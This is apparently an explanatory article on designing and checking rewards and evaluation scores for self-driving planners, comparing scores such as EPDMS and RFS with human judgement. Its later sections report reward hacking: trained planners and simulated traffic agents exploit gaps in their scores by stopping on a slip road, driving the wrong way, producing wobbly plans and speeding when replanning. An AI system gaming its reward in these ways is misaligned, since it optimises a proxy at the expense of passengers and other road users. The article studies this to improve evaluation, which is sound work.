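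The two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing how fast the agent learned gave 0.11. With 107 rewards and four training algorithms, the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. A designer who picks the top-ranked reward under one set-up may therefore know little about how it will do under another. These rankings covered all of training, so they partly reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how they behaved at the end.

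Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to design a reward for the same world. Sixteen submitted rewards for which the best possible policy failed at the task. Most of these faults showed up only in some layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. An expert who watched an agent in a layout where the reward worked could easily have missed the problem.

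Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them chose a reward that scored 1,031 with a particular algorithm over one that scored 138,092.

A common mistake was to score each situation by how good it looked and forget that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A driving reward with a small bonus for every second at a safe following distance has the same weakness, because the car can collect a larger total bonus by taking longer.

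These results come from one simple grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to driving. But a driving engineer has more terms to tune and many more scenes to watch, which probably makes the problem worse. Testing on difficult scenes may still miss faults. In one simulation in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a faulty driving reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road that a standard measure of difficulty had rated as easy.

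Language models can now run the whole cycle of writing a reward, training a policy and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots and found that later rounds mostly adjusted weights and brought smaller gains. On humanoid tasks such as walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural. A hand-scripted robot that hopped backwards scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was itself at fault. Automating the cycle reduces the effort involved, but it can still only improve what the final score measures.

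Knox and colleagues accept tuning a reward after watching a trained car if the tuning affects only a separate shaping reward, or if watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. They also suggest a way to check for loopholes. If a car has a bad habit, such as circling to collect progress points, the engineer compares the return of that drive with the return of the same drive with only the habit removed. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably encouraging the habit. The engineer can make the same comparison before training for any habit that someone anticipates.

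### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The preference check gives a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, the engineer ranks the same drives by their returns, and the coefficient is Kendall's correlation between the two rankings:

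(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four options, one of which is a gamble.

| Option | Return | Rank by return | Person's likely rank |
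|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Of the six possible pairs, only the gamble and staying parked are in the wrong order. The coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

If the engineer lowers the crash return to −100, the gamble averages −1, all six pairs agree, and the coefficient rises to 1. But a gamble with a 5% chance of a crash would still average 4.5 and rank above staying parked. A coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the drives in the set, so the set should include gambles with a crash risk close to what people would accept. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so swapping the order of two almost identical safe drives lowers it as much as ranking a crash above staying parked.

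An engineer can calculate the coefficient without training anything. Changing the reward's units doesn't affect it, and neither does the safe kind of shaping that rewards changes in a situation's score, as long as the drives being compared start from the same situations. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking drives that differ widely. In the grid world with food and water, 12 examples gave nearly the same result as 1,200, but driving is much more varied, so 12 drives would probably be too few.

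In their first user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for that grid world. When they could see the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better agents 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the rewards. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the true measure of success, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human rankings.

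In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task with human judgements. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landing attempts, and the practitioners saw 15 of those pairs. After each change to the weights, all eleven saw the new return for every attempt, and six also saw the coefficient.

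Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. Both groups could see which pairs their reward ranked wrongly, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve.

The result is promising but could easily have been different. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which is possible only if one of its five members designed a reward that nearly always worked and the other four designed rewards that almost never did. One more success would have doubled the group's average. Participants who saw the coefficient also did only slightly less tuning, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. That led Muslimani and colleagues to develop Soft-TAC, which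 learns a reward from the same measure.

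## Comparing the score with human judgement

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward with one person's ranking of a few drives. Other researchers have run larger tests on recorded traffic, mostly to evaluate EPDMS, the score that multiplies several gates by a weighted average. They collect human judgements in different ways, and each method can miss something.

| Test | What a good score should do | What the test can miss |
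|---|---|---|
| Score recorded human drives | Give careful drivers high marks | Bad drives that also get high marks |
| Ask which of two drives is better | Rank the chosen drive higher | Whether either drive is acceptable |
| Ask whether a drive is reasonable | Rank reasonable drives above unreasonable ones | Differences between two reasonable drives |
| Ask for a mark out of ten | Give similar marks | Anything the marking scheme leaves out |

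### How human drivers score

Song and colleagues, who built the DriveCritic dataset, calculated EPDMS for the human drives in NAVSIM. Trained drivers recorded these drives, so their average scores should be close to 1 if EPDMS matches expert judgement. The averages were 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. The drivers scored almost perfectly on collisions, but on the test scenes they averaged only 0.87 for progress and 0.87 for lane keeping.

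A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Song and colleagues looked at low-scoring scenes and found drivers who had moved over to get around something or slowed for a good reason.

According to the published averages, slow progress lowers the average human score on the test scenes by about 0.04, and poor lane keeping lowers it by less than 0.02. Traffic-light failures lower it by nearly 0.03, because a drive that fails that check scores zero overall and about 3% of the human drives fail it. Either trained drivers disobeyed a light in those scenes or the check is sometimes wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the averages.

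These figures can't include the official filter, because the filter would stop any human drive from losing points for leaving its lane. The planner in *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores 0.909 on the same test scenes, slightly above the human average, but the two numbers aren't comparable if the planner's score includes the filter.

### Choosing between two paths

To find out whether people agree with EPDMS, Song and colleagues paired each human drive with an alternative path from a fixed library. They chose two types of pairs in which they expected the score to fail.

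The first type of pair sets lane keeping against progress. In most, the human left the lane and made good progress, while the alternative stayed in the lane but scored at least 0.2 lower on progress. Some pairs reverse the roles, so that a judge can't succeed just by favouring the path that leaves the lane. The annotator chose the human drive in 608 of 663 test pairs (91.7%).

The second type is the 503 pairs described earlier, which differ only in progress. The faster alternative scored at least 0.2 higher than the human drive, and both paths had perfect scores on everything else. The annotator chose the human drive in 304 pairs (60.4%).

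EPDMS agreed with the annotator in 41.4% of the 1,166 test pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Much of the disagreement follows from how the researchers chose the pairs. In the progress-only pairs, EPDMS must score the faster path higher because nothing else differs, so it can agree with the annotator only in the 199 where the annotator also preferred the faster path.

In the lane-keeping pairs, the weights determine which driver scores higher. Leaving the lane loses 2 of the 16 points and progress is worth 5, so EPDMS ranks the driver who left the lane first only if that driver's progress score is more than 0.4 higher. Suppose a driver moves out to pass a parked van and gets 0.9 for progress, while the alternative stays in the lane and gets 0.6. The driver scores 13.5/16 and the alternative 14/16, but the annotator would probably have chosen the driver.

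The 41.4% is therefore good evidence that EPDMS handles these situations badly, but it doesn't estimate how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary driving. Estimating that would require pairs drawn at random, or at least without regard to the score.

Song and colleagues also trained a judge, a model that uses camera images and a map of the scene to pick the better path. Its choice matched the annotator's 76.0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5, which was given the same instructions but no extra training.

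However, always choosing the human drive would have been right in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The judge isn't told which path is the human's, so it can't follow that rule directly, but it may have learned to recognise paths that look human. Lane-keeping pairs make up more than half of the training data, and for these the researchers labelled the human drive as better without anyone looking at the pair. Swapping the order of the two paths changed about 18% of the judge's verdicts.

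The paper's main author was the only annotator and discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Song and colleagues say they didn't measure whether a second person would agree.

### Asking whether a drive is reasonable

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators a simpler question, whether the driving followed reasonable practice in the circumstances. Crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck can count as reasonable, but staying in the opposite lane too long does not. Annotators judged 15.3% of the dataset's 33,577 two-second windows unreasonable.

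The researchers tested EPDMS on 1,083 of these windows and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random guessing would get 50%, and 100% is perfect. EPDMS got 57.67%, while the larger version of the researchers' own system, DriveJudge, got 78.90%.

AUC is more informative than accuracy here because 76.7% of the test windows are reasonable, so a score that rated every window reasonable would be 76.7% accurate. GPT-5.4 got almost exactly that accuracy when asked to score the drives directly, but its AUC was 48.59%, which means its scores hardly separated good driving from bad.

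Selection also affects this test, because the researchers looked for human driving with low rule-based scores. Even the reasonable drives in the dataset therefore tend to score badly. EPDMS would probably distinguish good driving from bad more accurately in a random sample.

### Letting a model choose the rules

DriveJudge keeps rules like those in EPDMS but has a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, decide which ones apply. Its score is

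S = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w

Here s is the plan's score on a rule and w is the rule's weight. The model sets g to 1 if the rule applies in the scene and 0 if it doesn't. The product on the left covers the gates for collisions, driving against traffic and leaving the drivable area. The fraction covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. When g is 0, a gate becomes 1 and a weighted term drops out of both sums in the fraction.

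Suppose that waiting behind the double-parked van scores 0.3 for progress and satisfies every other rule. Driving around it with room to spare scores 0.9 for progress, but ½ for driving direction and 0 for lane keeping. Progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and comfort each have a weight of 2.

| Plan | All rules apply | Lane keeping and direction switched off |
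|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pass with room to spare | 0.41 | 0.96 |

Switching off the two rules reverses the order to the one most people would want. Unlike the official EPDMS filter, this change doesn't depend on what the recorded driver did.

This depends on the model switching off the right rules. The images it receives include the plan it is scoring, so it could switch off different rules for two plans in the same scene. If it switched off the progress rule only for the plan where the car waits, waiting would score 1 and beat passing.

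The researchers used the annotators' answers to teach the model which rules to switch off. If people called a drive reasonable but it did badly on a rule, the researchers marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene in the training data. Even with rules switched off according to the annotators' answers, the score matched only 93.8% of the labels. Switching rules off only removes penalties, so the score still misses faults that no rule measures. For example, neither DriveJudge nor EPDMS has a rule against making an oncoming driver brake.

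Sun, Xie and colleagues also compared eight planners. DriveJudge scored all of them higher than EPDMS did, but ranked them in the same order except for swapping third and fourth place. EPDMS's mistakes in unusual scenes therefore made little difference to this ranking. They could matter more for a planner that uses EPDMS to choose its path, because it would make that choice separately in each scene.

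DriveJudge was tested only in open loop, on fixed plans and recorded traffic. The results don't show how well it would judge a car whose actions change what other drivers do, or how a planner trained on it would behave.

### What filtering did to the pairs

Sun, Xie and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 they considered ambiguous, such as one in which one car creeps forward and the other stays still. On the remaining 862 pairs, EPDMS matched the label 56.50% of the time, the DriveCritic judge 76.33% and DriveJudge 82.83%.

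The improvement for EPDMS from 41.4% to 56.5% seems to come almost entirely from the choice of pairs. EPDMS was right on about 483 pairs in the full set and about 487 in the filtered one, so nearly all the removed pairs must have been ones it got wrong.

Another baseline picks the path closer to the human drive. One path in each pair is the human drive, so the baseline always picks it. This matched the annotator's choice in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.53%). In the full set, the annotator had chosen the human drive 912 times. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human drive in all 304 removed pairs.

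That is also exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower human drive. The match is unlikely to be chance, though the totals don't prove that these were the pairs removed. If they were, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair, and the test no longer checks whether a judge can tell when a driver should hold back.

DriveJudge's 82.83% is still well above the 70.53% for always choosing the human, but it had extra training on pairs like these. Before that training, the smaller version had learned only from the reasonable-or-not labels and matched 58.8% of the pair choices, little better than EPDMS. A score can therefore learn to recognise unreasonable driving without learning which of two drives people prefer, so an engineer who needs a score to do both should test it on each task.

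### Marks out of ten

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's dataset of 4,021 short recordings of unusual situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for a critical moment in each recording, starting each path at 10 points and deducting points for faults. At least one of the three paths had to be good.

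| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Illegal | 2 |
| Reacts too late | 2 |
| Brakes unnecessarily or too cautiously | 1 |
| Hesitates or makes inefficient progress | 1 |

Song and colleagues had complained that without a public rubric nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. The rubric helps, but it is itself a sum with hand-chosen weights. If it is applied literally, a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8, and so does one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. Both marks are above 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the lowest mark for a safe path. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, and they decide how much more. This probably lowers the mark for most collisions.

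A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three marked paths. The rater feedback score (RFS) therefore gives its plan the mark of a nearby path, reduced if the plan is too far away:

mark × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

The score compares the plan's position with a marked path at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At each time, it divides the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the path by the allowed distances, and d is the larger result. At 11 metres per second or more, the plan may be up to 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds, and up to 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres ahead or behind at 5 seconds. These limits shrink at lower speeds. The score uses the marked path that gives the best result, averages the results for the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

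For example, suppose a fast-moving car's plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after 3 seconds, but within the limits after 5 seconds. The plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, so its RFS is the average, 6.6.

A plan that stays within the limits gets the full mark, however much its difference from the marked path matters in the scene. If the marked path passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and the plan leaves 0.6 metres, both can score 10. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that crashes can score the same as a sensible plan that the raters never saw.

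*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found real cases of such errors. One plan scored 10 although it did not yield to a cyclist. The human driver yielded, but the path that the raters marked 10 did not. Another plan scored 10 while heading towards the edge of the road.

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with average displacement error, the older measure of how far a plan strays from the path the driver took. Across 19 planners, the two scores were only loosely correlated, so RFS measures something different. To check that the difference is an improvement, they scored four versions of one planner, each with a feature that should help in unusual scenes, such as more cameras. RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This result is reassuring but indirect, because it relies on the researchers' expectations about the planners and not on new ratings of the plans.

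Small differences in RFS also mean little. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports a score of 8.135 on Waymo's hidden test, 0.056 above the previous best published result of 8.079. When Li, Sun and colleagues trained the same planner twice and changed only the random starting values, the two copies' scores differed by 0.054.

### Whose judgement it is

A researcher, hired annotators and Waymo's raters made these judgements. All of them watched from outside the car, and none was a passenger, a cyclist or an oncoming driver.

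A recording of how someone drives is a poor guide to how that person wants to be driven. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, participants on average preferred a more defensive style than their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

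The preference for caution also depended on the manoeuvre. It was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the others, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car, and on average they preferred something bolder than their own driving. One complained that a car had left too much room, without realising that it was replaying their own drive. So an engineer can't simply take human driving and raise the weight on safety margin everywhere. Basu and colleagues offered only four styles, so we can't tell from the study what participants would have chosen from a wider range.

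Averages can also hide differences between passengers. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* found that the car's style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings, and that anxious drivers felt much less relaxed during the rides.

### How far people agree

Even people doing the same job disagree. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos and asked which car drove more reasonably. Sixty-five people made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers combined each pair's judgements into a crowd verdict.

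They also fitted a weighted sum to these verdicts, using 14 measures of rule-breaking, such as speeding or passing too close to a pedestrian. The table shows how often it matched the crowd's verdict on pairs not used in the fitting.

| Share of people on the larger side | Pairs | Fitted sum matches the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 54.3% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.3% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 70.6% |
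| 80–90% | 268 | 80.8% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 90.4% |

On 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of people agreed, while on about one pair in nine they split almost evenly. If we take the middle of each range, two people picked at random would agree on roughly 75% of the pairs. A score that matches one annotator three-quarters of the time could therefore match them about as often as a second annotator would. DriveCritic's 76.0% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with its author.

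The median annotator matched the crowd verdict 84.1% of the time, and the fitted sum matched it 79.1% of the time. A random forest, which can combine the measures more flexibly, reached 82.3%. Its 3.2-point lead over the fitted sum is slightly larger than the uncertainty in either figure, which is about 2.5 points. Adding up the terms therefore seems to lose some accuracy, though not much when the terms are good and the weights come from data. A set of priorities that experts wrote without seeing the data did almost as well as the fitted sum, at 78.4%, with a small fitted model handling the pairs that the priorities couldn't rank.

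In one pair, one car hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the car that hit the vehicle, but both the fitted sum and the random forest ranked the car that hit the pedestrian higher. The experts' priorities matched the majority because they put harm to pedestrians first. Overall agreement counts this serious error the same as a mistake about lane position, so an engineer should check the most serious pairs separately.

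Sometimes people agreed with one another and the experts' rules were wrong. In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The experts' priorities ranked the two cars the other way, because they treated any driving on the wrong side as worse than poor clearance. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the car that the clearance rule had scored as worse, because the other car was going much faster near pedestrians and the rule hadn't allowed enough for speed.

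Some of the disagreement came from the videos. Helou and colleagues note that it wasn't always clear from them whether a collision had happened, and that viewers can't easily judge speed or comfort from a simulation. The scenes also had no bicycles or traffic lights, and the other road users didn't react to the car.

People would still disagree about some scenes even if the pictures were clearer. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators each listed every acceptable action in 1,768 scenes with unusual obstacles. Their lists were identical in 78.51% of scenes, which is a strict measure because one extra action counted as a disagreement. They agreed less about road hazards, where one person might accept slowing down in the lane while another preferred steering around the hazard or stopping.

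When people disagree like this, an engineer can let the score accept several actions, as CoLT-Drive's lists do, or give less weight to pairs on which the annotators disagreed. A score that allows only one right answer would penalise a planner for doing what many careful drivers would do.

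## What happens when a planner is trained on the score

Most tests of a score against human judgement use recorded drives or fixed paths, which nobody has optimised for the score. A score can match human judgement on these and still be a poor training reward, because training changes the drives being ranked. Suppose a score ranks 99 in 100 plans sensibly and rates the other one far too highly. It will rarely mislead anyone comparing ordinary plans, but a planner trained on it produces more of whatever scores highest, so the overrated plan may become its usual one.

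In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to control some of the cars in simulated traffic joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars made no progress.

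The switch from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, and five led to worse results on the real aim. In most cases the faulty reward was strongly correlated with the true one, so a high correlation doesn't make a reward safe to train on.

### Three blind spots

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same problem in driving scores. They tested released planners that came in two versions, one from before optimisation and one from after, without retraining either. In most pairs, the earlier version had learned by imitating recorded human drives, and the later version had then trained with PDMS, or something close to it, as the reward. They found three ways driving can get worse without lowering the score.

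The simplest problem is omission. PDMS has no term for driving on the wrong side of the road. To test the effect, the researchers shifted route-following plans sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs in which the original and shifted plans both passed the gates, made almost equal progress, and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted plans drove an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet the mean difference in PDMS was about 0.00002. Adding a gate for driving direction would have lowered the wrong-way plans' scores by 0.80 on average.

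Pass marks, such as the one for comfort, also hide differences between the drives that meet them. Across all planners and scenes in the main test, planners failed the comfort mark in only 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%). One of the six comfort checks can never fail, because the simulation always sets sideways acceleration to zero.

Pass marks also produce ties. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of about 147 in each tie. Peak sideways acceleration in the tied plans ranged from about 1 to over 6 m/s², so PDMS did not favor the gentler ones.

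The third blind spot comes from the simulated controller that steers the car along the plan. PDMS is computed from the car's motion, after the controller has smoothed out sharp changes in the plan. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing each planned position from DiffusionDrive v2 with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% to 74% of the wobble in the plans' headings but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wobbly plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878.

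Replacing the comfort pass mark with a graded measure doesn't solve this, because the measure still applies to the smoothed motion. In tests of three graded measures, DiffusionDrive v2 kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the earlier DiffusionDrive.

### Before and after optimisation

The table shows four planners on NAVSIM's standard test scenes, with the earlier version's result first. Heading wobble, in radians, adds up how sharply a plan's rate of turn changes. Tracking gap, in metres, is the furthest the simulated car gets from its plan. Lower is better for both.

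| Measure | ReCogDrive (smaller model) | DiffusionDrive | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| EPDMS | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.715 → 0.812 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
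| Heading wobble | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Tracking gap | 0.575 → 0.893 | 0.584 → 1.240 | 0.609 → 0.564 | 0.743 → 0.745 |

After training on the score, ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive had higher PDMS, but their plans were more than three times as wobbly and went the wrong way slightly more often. A larger ReCogDrive model changed in the same directions. DiffusionDrive's gain in EPDMS is too small to distinguish from zero. The two versions of DiffusionDrive may also differ in more than their training, since Zhu and colleagues compared them as released.

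Much of the added roughness did not reach the simulated car. ReCogDrive's planned acceleration peaked at 1.14 m/s² on average before the reward training and 2.84 afterwards, but the car's actual peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Passengers feel the car's motion, so a rough plan does them no harm as long as the controller can smooth it. The roughness would matter more in a car whose controller followed the plan more closely.

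Some of the improvement was real. In the first stage of Cao and colleagues' two-stage test, the smaller ReCogDrive model stayed within the drivable area in 91% of scenes after training, up from 83%. But its extended-comfort score, which measures consistency between plans, fell from 0.76 to 0.33. Its overall score across both stages hardly changed.

Plan-R1, another planner, was trained on a reward that included a pass/fail comfort term but no penalty for jerk below the limit, so a passing mark could hide differences in how smoothly it drove. In nuPlan's closed-loop test, its overall score rose from 0.855 to 0.889 when other cars replayed their recorded motion, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when they reacted.

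| Plan-R1 | Other cars replay recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak lengthwise jerk (m/s³) | 0.765 → 0.901 | 0.845 → 1.051 |
| Comfort score | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.996 → 0.987 |

Peak jerk rose by 18% and 24%, while the comfort score fell by at most 0.009. The higher peaks are still only about a quarter of the usual limit of 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might not mind the difference. The same training made Plan-R1's plans less wobbly and kept it on the road more often.

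NoRD is a counterexample, because training with PDMS as the reward improved it on every measure in the table except the tracking gap, which didn't clearly change. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from producing strange ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explanation but say they haven't tested it.

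A selection rule can exploit a blind spot in the score without any training. TOAD searches for higher-scoring plans while keeping the planner's weights fixed. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised PDMS by 0.008 but lowered the driving-direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. The drop was smaller with TOAD's own rule for choosing the final plan, which penalises discomfort and straying from the planner's original proposals. In a version of TOAD whose score included driving direction, search slightly improved the driving-direction score.

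### The same planners with and without a controller

Zhu and colleagues ran five planners in a closed-loop simulator called WorldEngine to test whether the gains lasted when the planners had to keep replanning. They used 288 four-second scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed in similar ones. Each planner made a new plan every half second, and other cars replayed their recorded motion.

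The researchers executed the plans in two ways. In one, a simulated controller steered a model of a car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car to exactly where the plan put it half a second later and gave it the speed implied by the plan. Each planner's first plan was identical under both methods. The table gives average PDMS before and after optimisation.

| Planner | With a controller | Change | Playback | Change |
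|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 when tested with a controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 when tested under playback. An engineer who used only one of these methods could conclude that the training had worked well or that it had made the planner much worse, depending on the method.

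The loss under playback seems to build up as the planner replans. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for all four seconds. Switching from the controller to playback then changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005.

In one example, a car approached a junction at 4.9 metres per second (18 km/h). The imitation-trained Qwen-Drive stopped at first, then continued slowly towards the junction and was still on the road after 14 seconds. The reward-trained version reached 17.1 metres per second (62 km/h) within four seconds and left the road.

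The trained planner kept predicting that the car would slow down, but the car didn't, because the planner replaced each plan before the simulator reached the part where the car slowed. Suppose a plan has the car travelling at 6 metres per second after half a second and 5.5 after one second. The simulator carries out only the first half second, so the car is then travelling at 6. The planner now makes a new plan, which has the car travelling at 7.5 at the one-second mark, instead of 5.5. The new plan may also have the car slowing down later, but the planner will replace it before then, so the car speeds up.

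Zhu and colleagues picked this scene from 19 where the trained planner failed in a similar way, but the pattern behind it was common. Across 287 scenes in the same set of playback runs, 83% of the trained planner's plans had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. Yet in 196 of those scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. This happened in only one scene before the reward training.

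### How much the reward explains

Zhu and colleagues conclude that whether the training helped depends on how the plans are executed and what the planner then receives as input. They don't claim that Qwen-Drive learned to speed up from PDMS. One possible explanation is that the controller masked faults in the plans during training, so the reward never penalised them, but the researchers haven't isolated which faults. Qwen-Drive's tracking gap shrank after training, which doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation.

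Qwen-Drive's reward also differed slightly from PDMS. It weighted progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2, and added a reward for staying close to the recorded human path. The comparison used only the released versions of each planner, so it can't show whether another training run would produce the same fault.

WorldEngine came with playback, but no real car can jump to the next point of its plan. The results with a controller are probably closer to how these planners would drive on a road, and all five planners improved with a controller. The playback results show that some of these improvements depend on the controller, which would matter to anyone who moved a planner to a different car.

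Qwen-Drive's results were more favourable in another simulator, AlpaSim. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their planner there in 916 closed-loop scenes. Reward training halved the share of scenes in which the car left the road, from 24% to 12%. Close encounters that were the car's fault fell from 12% to 11%, while all close encounters rose from 38% to 41%. Progress fell from 54% to 48%, so the planner had become more cautious in AlpaSim, the opposite of what happened at the junction. Zhou and colleagues warn that further gains near the top of PDMS may increasingly reflect adaptation to the scoring formula.

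### Rewarding the plan or the drive

Four of the researchers from the September comparison then trained a planner themselves. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) wanted to prepare released models for a real vehicle different from the ones the models were built for. They adapted one of these models, SimWAM, using 13.2 km of ordinary driving they had recorded in a city centre. They tested the adapted planner on 90 four-second events in a simulator that generates the camera view as the car moves. The released planner had failed in half of these events when they scored its plans in open loop.

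Their score was EPDMS with extra gates for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic. They first trained the planner to imitate the recorded driver, then continued training it with one of several rewards, doing three runs for each reward. An event counts as a success if the car has no at-fault collisions, stays on the road, obeys traffic rules and doesn't stall.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions | Rule violations |
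|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Imitation, then reward for the executed drive | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a human motion anchor | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Rewarding the whole plan gave the best open-loop score but the worst closed-loop success rate. Most of the gain in the open-loop score came from comfort. Success fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, which is only about six events in 90, but collisions and rule violations also rose.

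The likely reason is that the car carries out only the first half second of each plan before the planner replaces it. When the researchers varied the car's current speed and kept the camera images fixed, the imitation-trained planner began its plans 0.64 metres per second too fast on average. If nothing slowed the car, an error of that size in each of seven successive plans would add about 4.5 metres per second to the car's speed. Such an error barely changes the score. Making the first part of the human driver's path 1 metre per second faster changed its score by less than 0.001 on average.

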